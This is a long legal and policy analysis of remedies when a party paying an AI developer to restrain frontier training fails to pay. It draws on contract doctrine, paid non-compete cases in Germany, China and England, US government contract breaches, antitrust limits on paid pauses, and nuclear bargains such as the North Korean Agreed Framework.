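A developer may learn that payment is in doubt before any payment is late. The payer's government might propose a budget without the money, or its finance director might say that funds are tight. Such a statement is usually too vague to count as a *repudiation*, which is a clear refusal to perform or a deliberate act that makes performance impossible. Garvin explains that until the second half of the twentieth century, American law gave a supplier few options when its customer seemed to be running out of money. A supplier that stopped deliveries as a precaution was itself in breach of the contract.

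The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, introduced a right to demand assurance that the other party will perform. A party with reasonable grounds for concern can make the demand in writing, and can suspend its own performance while it waits if that is commercially reasonable. If the other party does not give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, it is treated as having repudiated the contract. Section 251 of the Restatement extends the rule to other contracts but does not set a fixed number of days. By 1998 many American states had adopted this wider rule and one had rejected it. The United Nations convention on international sales has a similar rule, which could apply to a contract for chips.

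The developer should make this demand before it resumes. In the Restatement's example, the owner of a concert hall reasonably concludes that an airline strike will keep a string quartet from arriving in time, and rents the hall to someone else. The quartet charters a plane and arrives, so the owner must pay damages. He would have owed nothing if the strike had kept the quartet away. A developer that restarts a training run because it expects a default likewise risks owing damages if the other party then performs.

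The grounds for concern must have arisen after the contract was made, and they cannot be a risk the developer accepted when it signed. Annual budget votes are a known risk of dealing with a government, so a close vote might not be enough. Garvin raises a related objection to the whole doctrine. A seller who charges more because the buyer may default has already been paid for that risk, so letting it demand security later gives it extra protection for free. On this view, a developer that doubted the payer, and so asked for $120 million for a restraint costing $100 million, should not also be able to demand a guarantee. Garvin would still keep some role for the doctrine, because psychological research suggests that people underestimate the chance of default and so charge too little for it.

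English law has no general right of this kind. A developer with an English contract would have to wait for a missed payment or a clear refusal to pay, unless the contract gave it a stronger right.

### Germany: unpaid employees can withdraw, but at a price

Courts have rarely, if ever, ruled on a paid restraint on AI development. The closest tested precedent is the paid non-compete, in which one side gives up work it could do and the other pays it for each month of restraint. The comparison is imperfect because labour law protects employees, who are usually weaker than their employers, and a court might show less sympathy to a large company.

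German law requires employers to compensate employees for a non-compete. Bird & Bird explain that an employer must pay at least half of the employee's last total pay, for at most two years. In *10 AZR 448/15* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held that a non-compete without any promised compensation is void, and that a general clause meant to rescue invalid terms cannot save it. In *8 AZR 63/24* (2025), it held that payments from virtual share options count as part of that total pay if the employee exercised the options while still employed. This matters in technology companies, where shares can make up much of a person's pay.

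An employer can waive the restraint without the employee's consent only before the employment ends. If it does, the employee is free to compete once he leaves, but the employer must keep paying until a year after the waiver.

In the German case 10 AZR 392/17, a technical manager resigned from his company effective 31 January 2016. He had agreed not to work for a competitor for three months, in return for half of his monthly salary of €6,747.20. The February payment did not arrive. According to the appeal judgment, Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg's *4 Sa 564/16* (2017), he wrote to the company on 1 March and gave it until 4 March to pay. The company's representatives refused. On 8 March he wrote that he no longer felt bound by the non-compete "ab sofort" (with immediate effect).

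He then sued for all three months, €10,120.80. He said he had written the second email out of defiance, to make the company pay, and had kept to the restraint throughout while living on unemployment benefit. The first court awarded him the full amount. The appeal court held that his email was a valid withdrawal under the general rules of the Civil Code, which allow one side to withdraw after the other has missed a reasonable deadline. From then on, he was free to compete and the company no longer had to pay him. He received €4,244.20, for February and the first eight days of March, and had to pay three-fifths of the legal costs. The Federal Labour Court upheld the decision, and L&E Global's *A possible withdrawal from a post-contractual non-compete obligation* confirms that the company owed him nothing from 9 March.

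That one email cost him €5,876.60, although by his own account he observed the restraint for the whole period the company had asked for. He would have done better to sue without declaring himself free of it. A developer under a similar rule would have to choose between freedom from the restraint and future compensation, and its lawyers would need to check every angry letter for such a declaration before it was sent.

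An unpaid party should also withdraw from the agreement before it competes. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a clause that retroactively cancelled a managing director's compensation if he broke the non-compete, according to DLA Piper's *Retroactive cancellation of non-competition compensation* (2024). A director with such a clause could lose payment even for the months in which he had complied, whereas the technical manager kept what he had earned before he withdrew.

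### China: release after three months, or sooner after a reminder

Chinese law gives the employee a clearer deadline. If the employer is responsible for three months of non-payment, the employee may ask an arbitration committee or court to end the non-compete. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) also sets out a two-year limit on non-competes and, for contracts that name no sum, a default rate of 30 per cent of average pay over the previous twelve months.

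In September 2025 China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued guidelines that shorten the wait before an unpaid employee may stop complying with a non-compete. According to DLA Piper's *From Reinstatement to Non-Competes* (2025), the employee may stop if payment is more than a month late after a reminder, or after three months without payment. The guidelines also recommend compensation of half the employee's pay when the restraint lasts more than a year. They do not bind the courts, though judges may find them persuasive, so an employee who relied on the one-month rule would still be taking a risk.

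In a dispute between a leading Chinese quantitative hedge fund and its former trading strategist, the fund had a reason for stopping payment. The contract required him to report his new employment during the restraint, and he did not. The fund stopped paying from the second month. After more than three months without payment, he told the fund that the non-compete was over. He claimed the unpaid compensation, and the fund claimed more than RMB 4 million from him for breach.

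Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *China Trends and Developments*, describe three different rulings on whether a fund could stop paying a man under a non-compete because he had not filed reports. The arbitration commission treated his failure to report as a breach of the non-compete and ordered him to pay damages. The first court agreed that the fund could stop paying, but it also found that he was working for a competitor and held him liable for that. The appeal court overturned the ruling. It reasoned that the fund was paying him for giving up his choice of employer, not for filing reports, so the missing reports did not justify stopping payment. The non-payment had therefore ended the restraint, and the court did not have to decide whether he had competed.

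Liang and colleagues note that other Chinese courts often take the same view. This view would protect an AI developer from a payer that used a late report as an excuse to stop paying. But the analogy is weaker for AI, because a secret training run is much harder to discover than where a strategist works. Inspection and reporting may be the only evidence that a developer is complying, so a court could reasonably regard them as part of what the payer is buying.

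### England: General Billposting and later doubts

The leading English case is *General Billposting Co v Atkinson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1908 and which was reported in 1909. A company wrongfully dismissed its manager, whose contract barred him from competing after he left. He won damages, and the House of Lords held that the company could no longer enforce the bar because its own breach had ended the contract.

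The breach in that case was a dismissal, but the same reasoning covers any breach that goes to the root of a contract, such as a refusal to pay. As in Germany, the employee has to treat the contract as over. The English rule has no fixed deadline like China's three months, so an unpaid party has to judge for itself whether the failure to pay is serious enough to count as such a breach.

Later judges have questioned the rule. English law now holds that ending a contract for breach cancels the duties still to be performed but not the whole agreement, and some terms are meant to operate after the contract ends. In *Rock Refrigeration v Jones* (1996), the Court of Appeal applied *General Billposting*, but Lord Justice Phillips doubted that a serious breach by the employer should release the employee from every restriction. *Campbell v Frisbee* (2002) left open whether such a breach releases an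 employee from a contractual duty of confidence. A developer that had received a rival's technology as part of its compensation might therefore regain the right to train large models but still have to keep that technology secret.

English law also offers an option for a developer that would prefer payment to release from the agreement. In White and Carter v McGregor, a 1961 Scottish appeal also on BAILII, a garage owner ordered three years of advertising on litter bins and cancelled the same day. The advertising company ignored the cancellation, displayed the advertisements for the full term and claimed the whole price. The House of Lords allowed the claim by three votes to two. The company could perform without the garage's cooperation, and a restrained developer can do so even more easily, because it only has to refrain from doing something. It could refuse to accept the payer's cancellation,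 continue to observe the restraint and claim the full sum, unless a court found that it had no legitimate interest in continuing.

American law is less favorable to the developer. Once a payer has clearly refused to pay, the developer generally cannot recover losses that it could have avoided by resuming the restrained work. The Restatement makes an exception if the payer has merely failed to answer a demand for assurance, and the developer may then keep observing the restraint without weakening its claim.

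### Injunctions for the payer, damages for the developer

A court can protect a restraint within days or weeks by issuing an injunction, an order that forbids the restricted activity while the case continues. Courts do this when money awarded later would be a poor substitute, and the payer has a fairly strong argument that it would be, because nobody can reverse the training of a dangerous model. A developer that has not been paid is owed only money, which a court can award later, so the court normally expects it to wait for judgment.

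A party that fails to pay what it promised may be refused an injunction to enforce the restraint. In *Northern Trust Investments, NA v. Domino*, a Florida appeal court agreed that a bank was unlikely to win its case because it had not rebutted a former employee's claim that the bank had refused to fund a bonus pool in full. The payer's default is most useful to a developer as a defence against such an injunction.

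Florida has since made that defence harder to use. Its CHOICE Act of 2025 allows restraints of up to four years, as Winston & Strawn's *Florida CHOICE Act Allows for Easier Enforcement of Noncompete and Garden Leave* explains, and requires courts to grant a preliminary injunction when the employer asks for one. According to a Florida Senate summary, an employee on garden leave (paid notice spent away from work) can have the injunction lifted for non-payment only on clear and convincing evidence, and only after the employer has had a reasonable chance to pay. Faegre Drinker's *Florida's CHOICE Act Takes Permitted Employer Protections to a New Level* adds that similar terms apply to non-competes, and that a successful employer may also recover damages. The act covers workers, not agreements between companies, but a similar law for AI would keep an unpaid developer bound until it had proved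 the non-payment.

A developer can easily prove that it has not been paid, and can sometimes win the overdue sum without a full trial. But the payer can force a full trial by alleging that the developer carried out a secret training run. The court must then examine the developer's computers and records, which may take years.

The loss from an ordinary missed instalment is simple to calculate. A contracts outline from NYU Law lists three ways of measuring damages. In the example at the start, the payer owed $100 million for a quarter of restraint that cost the developer $80 million and was worth $150 million to the payer. The usual measure puts the developer where it would have been if the payer had kept its promise, so it gives the developer $100 million plus interest. The second puts the developer where it would have been without any contract, which gives it only $80 million. The third is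 the benefit the payer received, which might come to $150 million, but American courts generally refuse it when the claimant has fully performed and is owed only a fixed sum. None of the three pays the developer separately for falling behind rivals in that quarter, because the agreed price of $100 million already covered that.

If the payer had promised chips or access to models, the restrained developer could claim separately for the competitive position it lost by not receiving them. Suppose a developer gave up one line of research in return for 50,000 chips that never came. It would have to prove with reasonable certainty what it would have trained on them, how good the model would have been, what customers would have paid and how quickly competitors would have matched it. It would have little sales history to rely on, because it had been holding back. By the time of the trial, the product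 might be several generations out of date, and each side could find an expert to give a different account of what would have happened.

Courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. In Chaplin v Hicks (1911), an English jury awarded £100 to an actress who had missed the final stage of a contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 prizes. Her chance of winning was roughly one in four and the prizes had known values, but nobody can estimate the odds or the prize in an AI race nearly as confidently.

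The same uncertainty strengthens the developer's case for terminating the agreement. Damages may not compensate for a loss that is difficult to prove, and under section 241 this makes the breach more likely to be material. A developer deprived of chips may therefore have a stronger claim to resume its research than to recover its losses from the delay.

### When the payer is a government

The United States can be sued for breaking a contract, and its courts hold it to largely the same rules as a private company. The Supreme Court restated this principle in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), a case about the government's delay in keeping a promise.

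In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid $156 million for leases that let them seek permission to drill off North Carolina. The government had promised to decide on a complete exploration plan within 30 days. In August 1990 a new law forbade any approval for at least 13 months. Officials told Mobil that its plan met every existing requirement but that they could not approve it. The delay grew to at least four years. The Supreme Court held that the government had repudiated the contracts and ordered it to return the money, whether or not the companies would ever have been allowed to drill.

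The government also argued that the companies had given up their rights by continuing their applications after the new law took effect. The Court considered those steps too minor to have that effect. A developer that kept up routine contact with a government after a missed payment would probably keep its rights too, though it might lose them through years of silent compliance.

Justia records awards of about $78.2 million to each company. That was almost exactly what each had paid in 1981, so neither was compensated for two decades without the use of its money. A developer could not recover even what it gave as easily, because it would have given the government quarters of restraint rather than money, and no court can return that time.

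The Mobil judgment relied on United States v. Winstar (1996), which arose from the American savings-bank crisis. In the 1980s regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset, called supervisory goodwill, towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress largely abolished this treatment, and institutions that had relied on it fell short of their capital requirements. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. By the same reasoning, a government that contracted to compensate a developer would still owe damages if it then passed a law cancelling the payments.

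In Winstar, calculating the damages took longer than deciding who was liable. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions in the case, had taken over a failing Florida savings bank in 1981. In 1999 the trial court found its lost profits too speculative but awarded it $909 million, mostly for the burden it had lifted from the government. An appeal court rejected that measure too, and Glendale finally recovered about $381 million for losses from relying on the government's promise. In another savings-bank case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* argued that any breach was immaterial, that the owner had suffered no harm and that returning its money would be a windfall. A developer suing over a broken compensation promise can expect to face all three arguments.

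Maine Community Health Options v. United States (2020) dealt with a legislature that would not provide the money. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 encouraged insurers to sell policies to people whose medical costs were hard to predict, and said the government "shall pay" part of any large losses from 2014 to 2016. Congress then barred the health department from using its main funds to pay them. The insurers received 12.6 per cent of what they claimed for 2014, and the total shortfall grew to more than $12 billion. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government owed the money even though Congress had not appropriated it, and that the insurers could sue.

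| Claimant | Promise broken | Final ruling on the claim | Years | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobil and Marathon | 1990 | 2000 | 10 | about $78 million each |
| Glendale Federal | 1989 | 2004 | 15 | about $381 million |
| Health insurers | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | claims of over $12 billion upheld |

The insurers won largely because the law contained an unconditional promise. Many government contracts instead make payment "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress then provides nothing, the contractor usually has no claim, because the government has not broken a promise. A court that finds a breach can order payment from a permanent fund for judgments, without a new vote in Congress. But the court that hears large contract claims against the United States mostly awards money, so it could not normally make the government deliver chips or model access. If the developer is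 a state and the promise is in a treaty, there may be no court that can hear its claim.

Mobil could wait ten years for its refund because it had other oil fields. One of the four insurers in the Maine case, an Illinois non-profit called Land of Lincoln, went into liquidation in 2016, more than three years before the court ruled that the government owed the money.

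## When competition law makes the promise unenforceable

A developer that isn't paid what it was promised can sue only if the contract is lawful. If the promise came from a rival, the rival may argue that paying a competitor to hold back violates competition law, so no court should enforce the promise. This makes payments between rivals legally riskier than any other form of compensation, and riskier than a joint slowdown without payment.

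The main American rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They usually condemn price-fixing, division of markets and limits on output *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did harm. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage. The Supreme Court has applied each approach to a company that took money to stay out of a market.

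### Palmer and Actavis

Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) and a smaller firm, BRG, both sold courses for the Georgia bar examination. In 1980 HBJ agreed to leave Georgia, and BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ anywhere else. In return HBJ received $100 for each student BRG enrolled and 40 per cent of revenues over $350. BRG raised its price from $150 to $400. If the 40 per cent applied to each student's fee, HBJ collected $120 per student and BRG kept $280, nearly twice its old price.

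In Palmer v. BRG of Georgia (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agreement between two bar review companies, HBJ and BRG, to stay out of each other's territory, and held that it was unlawful on its face. HBJ had also licensed its course materials and brand to BRG, but this did not make the agreement lawful. The Court added that competitors may not divide markets between them even if they have never competed in the same one.

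Suppose a leading AI developer gave a smaller one 10 per cent of its subscription revenue to stop training models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If they sold to the same customers, a court would have trouble distinguishing the deal from Palmer. A fixed fee would look slightly better, because the smaller developer would not profit when the leader raised its prices, but it would still have accepted money to give up its place in the market. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* lists the redistribution of windfall profits among the forms of cooperation that may conflict with competition law. The conflict is most serious when the profits go to a rival that has agreed to limit its own development.

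The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel on which Solvay Pharmaceuticals had obtained a patent in 2003. Actavis applied to sell a generic version, and Solvay sued it for infringement. In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed to stay off the market until 2015, about five years before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies described the money as payment for marketing services.

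According to UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020), the Court chose to assess such settlements under the rule of reason. It refused to presume them illegal or to protect them merely because they stayed within the scope of the patent. The judgment, which the FTC publishes, treats the size of the payment as a strong sign that the patent holder has the market power to do harm. The parties may try to justify the payment, for example by showing that it reflects the value of real services or the legal costs avoided.

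This approach is more lenient than Palmer because Solvay had a patent. If the patent was valid, Solvay could lawfully have kept Actavis out without paying. An AI developer has no general right to stop its rivals from training large models, so the Actavis decision would help mainly if the two sides were settling a real dispute, such as a claim that one had copied the other's model. Even then, full compensation would be hard to justify. In the example at the start, compensation for the developer's lost business of $80 million a quarter would probably far exceed any saving in legal costs.

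European authorities have been stricter about payments for delay. In 2013 the European Commission fined the Danish drug company Lundbeck €93.8 million for paying generic drug makers to stay out of its market. It also fined the companies that accepted the payments a total of €52.2 million. An AI developer that accepts compensation for restraint could therefore be fined too.

### Why the unpaid developer may have no claim

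American courts will not enforce a promise if doing so would mean enforcing conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. In Kelly v. Kosuga (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because, he said, the sale was part of a scheme to keep other onions off the market. The Supreme Court made him pay, since he had bought real onions at a fair price. A developer that has only held back cannot make the onion seller's argument, because all it sold was its agreement to stay out of the market.

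The dispute in Kaiser Steel v. Mullins (1982) more closely resembles a missed compensation payment. Kaiser Steel had promised to contribute to a miners' union's benefit funds whenever it bought coal from producers outside the union's contract. It did not pay, and the Supreme Court allowed it to argue that the promise was illegal and therefore unenforceable. A payer that owed three instalments of $100 million could make the same argument. If the payer won, the developer would receive nothing for the $240 million in business it had lost.

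Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a prohibited agreement automatically void. The rest of the contract survives if a court can separate it from the unlawful terms, but a court could hardly separate a payment from the restraint it was meant to buy.

The same defence also releases the developer from the agreement. A payer that argues the agreement is illegal can't obtain an injunction to enforce it, so the developer loses the compensation it is owed but can resume work at once. That may be tolerable for a developer with low restart costs, but one whose team has dispersed gains little from being released.

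Raising the defence is also risky for the payer, which must argue in public that it took part in an unlawful agreement. Its customers could then sue for three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute clear violations as crimes. A profitable company would often do better to pay the $300 million. The defence is more attractive to a payer that already faces such lawsuits, or that is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose.

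A developer may also be able to recover money by suing over the restriction itself. In Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts (1968), the US Supreme Court let dealers sue over restrictions in contracts they had signed. In Courage v Crehan (2001), the European Court of Justice similarly held that a pub tenant could seek damages over his beer contract, unless he bore significant responsibility for the restriction. A small laggard that accepted a leader's terms under pressure might qualify, but a large company that negotiated the terms probably would not. Damages would cover only the harm the restriction caused, which might be less than the promised price and harder to prove.

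### Can safety justify the agreement?

In June 2026 Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the company expected to slow or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That month in Lawfare, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat such a pause as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. The terms that would make the pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, would also prove that the companies had an agreement, and a schedule of payments would be further proof.

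American courts have rejected safety as a reason for limiting competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the Court would not reconsider that decision for one industry. It took the same position in NCAA v. Alston (2021), saying that a group seeking special treatment because its restraints served important social goals should ask Congress.

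The best argument for a different result is that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm to people who have no dealings with its developers. Customers can reward a developer for a reliable chatbot, but the victims of a cyberattack by escaped AI agents may never have been customers, so they have no way to reward caution through the market. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But the engineers could have made a similar argument about people who cross bridges, and a judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

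Economic research supports the claim that competition can make AI development less safe. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a supporting model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. Under *Professional Engineers*, however, a court may refuse to consider evidence that competition is dangerous, and such evidence is instead a reason for Congress to change the law.

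Developers could instead argue that a pause helps competition. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some joint rules. Developers might say that customers will not trust frontier models without shared safety thresholds. This argument would fit the Court's test, but the Court still struck down the football limits, and developers have sold frontier models for years without such thresholds.

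A payment weakens all these arguments if the payer keeps developing, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model. The payment may reduce accidents, but a court would also see a dominant company removing a competitor.

### The exemption debate of 2026

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover a promise to stop training, let alone a payment for keeping that promise.

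FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could keep out challengers. He was giving a personal opinion, according to the Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October 7 the Trump administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Members of Congress and smaller technology companies also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

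Other critics considered an exemption unnecessary. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already approved the sharing of cybersecurity information between competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argued that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of sharing test results or accident reports, but it offers little reassurance to a company that wants to pay a rival to stop.

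Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, in a federal court in northern California on September 18 (Buist v. Anthropic PBC). They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown reduces the value of what subscribers buy. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want triple damages and an injunction.

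The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

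The plaintiffs' main difficulty may be proving that there was an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the complaint cites no internal documents. A signed contract with quarterly payments would give future plaintiffs that proof.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both on October 27. The judge refused to separate it from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, November 16, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to slow down or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

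### Safer routes

A developer that pauses on its own does not violate section 1, because it has made no agreement. Anthropic's six-week training delay is safe on this ground if the company decided on it alone. But if a rival promised compensation for such a pause, that would create an agreement. OpenAI's charter is a borderline case. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. Felstead considers the promise to stop competing unilateral by itself, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance, and the promise and the assistance together might then count as a limit on output.

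In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause related work. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells them all when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products, and a court might treat the separate contracts as one agreement among the developers. Compensation sent through the auditor would still be a payment from one developer to another.

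Rivals have more freedom when the restraint is *ancillary*, meaning that it supports a real joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. In Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises (1985), two retailers had built a store together and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. A federal appeal court judged the restriction under the rule of reason because the retailers might not have joined the project without it. The old bar on Microsoft's AGI research had a better chance under this test than a restraint bought with a payment alone, since it accompanied a large investment, a licence and a supply of computing power. A restraint does not qualify merely because it comes with a licence, though. HBJ could have licensed BRG without leaving Georgia.

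Developers have little official guidance on where this line lies. The American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) responded to their inquiry about new ones by asking for guidance on AI safety. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge registered research ventures by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products or divide markets, so it probably does not protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. A draft law from the Law Reform Institute would exempt sharing "information or assistance" about frontier risks. A payer who compensates a developer with technology might call that assistance,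 but the developer's promise to hold back would still need its own protection.

A legal order to stop avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective form of pacing. Companies may also ask for such a law together, and the Buist plaintiffs do not object to that. A court order would have the same effect. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four non-profit groups asked a California court in November to stop five companies from developing new models. If the groups won, the companies would have to stop without compensation.

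Informal approval from officials does not exempt a payment from competition law. In the 1930s, large American oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to stop it from pushing down prices, and said that federal officials had known and approved. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. A payment made in keeping with Trump's voluntary September accord would have no more protection.

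Compensation from a government is the safest kind under the Sherman Act, because the government is not a competitor paying a rival to stay out of the market, and each developer can sign its own contract with it. Developers would still break the law if they privately agreed on what price to demand. If the government wanted leading companies to fund the payments, it could impose a levy by statute, so that none of them had to make a deal with a company that was behind. A developer paid by the government would face the risk that a budget or an election could end its payments, instead of the risk that a court would declare its contract illegal.

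European governments also have to follow the EU's rules on state aid. A payment that favours one company may need the European Commission's approval in advance. If the government pays without it, the Commission can order the developer to return unlawful aid with interest, even if the developer has kept to the restraint throughout.

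## Nuclear agreements in which the promised benefits came late or not at all

A state that gives up part of a nuclear programme in return for fuel, reactors or trade can rarely go to court if the benefits do not arrive. It then decides for itself whether to keep to the limits it accepted, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have often recorded the exact date of that decision. North Korea, Iran and Ukraine each accepted such a bargain, and almost every other country has accepted a looser one under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

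| Agreement | Given up | Promised | What arrived, and when | How long restraint lasted after the shortfall | Cost of resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production at five sites | 500,000 tonnes of oil a year; two reactors, the first by 2003 | Oil until November 2002, up to four months late; no reactors | Five years after the first late oil; four weeks after the decision to stop it | Low for the small reactor, high for two unfinished ones |
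| Iran, 2015 | Most enrichment capacity and nearly all its enriched uranium | An end to nuclear-related sanctions | Relief from January 2016; US sanctions returned in 2018 | Nearly 14 months | Low |
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 strategic warheads | Reactor fuel; security assurances | Fuel from 1994; Russia broke its assurances in 2014 | Still in force | Prohibitive |
| NPT, 1968 | The option of building nuclear weapons | Civil nuclear technology; talks on disarmament | Uneven help, with no timetable | Decades, for nearly all members | Depends on the state's industry |

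### North Korea: oil that came late and then stopped

Plutonium for a bomb comes from used reactor fuel. By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor running at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction. In the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States on October 21, 1994, it promised to freeze all three reactors, a fuel factory and a plant for extracting plutonium. IAEA inspectors were monitoring the five sites by late November, according to *IAEA's Activities in North Korea*, a 1998 report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

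The United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it had given up. The agreement postponed North Korea's most difficult duties, dismantling the frozen plants and allowing an inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites, for at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

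An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), bought most of the oil with its members' contributions. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that KEDO delivered the full amount for 1996, 1997 and 1998, but met the October deadline only in 1996. It finished delivering the 1997 oil in January 1998 and the 1998 oil in February 1999. In some months it delivered no oil, while in October 1996 it delivered 103,500 tonnes, which North Korea's ports struggled to unload.

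The oil deliveries were late mainly because KEDO was short of money, although the sums were small. All the oil delivered up to July 1999 cost $222 million, yet by May 1997 KEDO owed about $46 million to banks and suppliers. North Korea asked for firm delivery dates, including for future years. It got its first schedule in February 1999, with a warning that the timing depended on funds that the members' legislatures had not yet approved.

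North Korea complained about the late oil but kept the plutonium freeze. The Arms Control Association reported that when KEDO missed the October 1997 deadline, Pyongyang publicly issued only a stiff reminder. This fits the stay-or-resume formula, since oil that arrives three months late keeps most of its value. A KEDO consultant estimated that a year's deliveries covered 45 per cent of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996.

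The reactors fell much further behind. The main construction phase began only in February 2000, and workers poured the concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. KEDO expected to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005, two years after the whole reactor was supposed to be finished. North Korea caused part of this delay. The agreement barred shipment of those components until North Korea had satisfied the IAEA that it had declared all its nuclear material. The inspectors said they needed three to four years to verify this, but North Korea refused even to discuss a programme for the work, so each side could say it was waiting for the other.

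In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. On November 14 KEDO decided to suspend the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. On December 12 North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped.

North Korea restarted the reactor within weeks. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korean staff had cut seals at the reactor by December 21 and, a day later, at the pool that held more than 8,000 used fuel rods. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that they had moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor by December 26. The last inspectors were due to leave on December 31. The reactor was running again by the end of February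 2003, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon in January 2004 and found the 50-megawatt reactor in very bad repair after nine years without work. The two reactors together could have produced far more plutonium than the small one, so the freeze had a lasting effect even though it ended in failure.

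### Did the broken promises end the Agreed Framework?

Those who blame the United States note that the plutonium freeze held for eight years and ended four weeks after KEDO voted to stop the oil. By then the reactors were years late. The United States had also promised to move towards normal political and economic relations, but by 2002 the two countries had not opened liaison offices in each other's capitals. They argue that North Korea therefore had little left to lose by resuming plutonium production.

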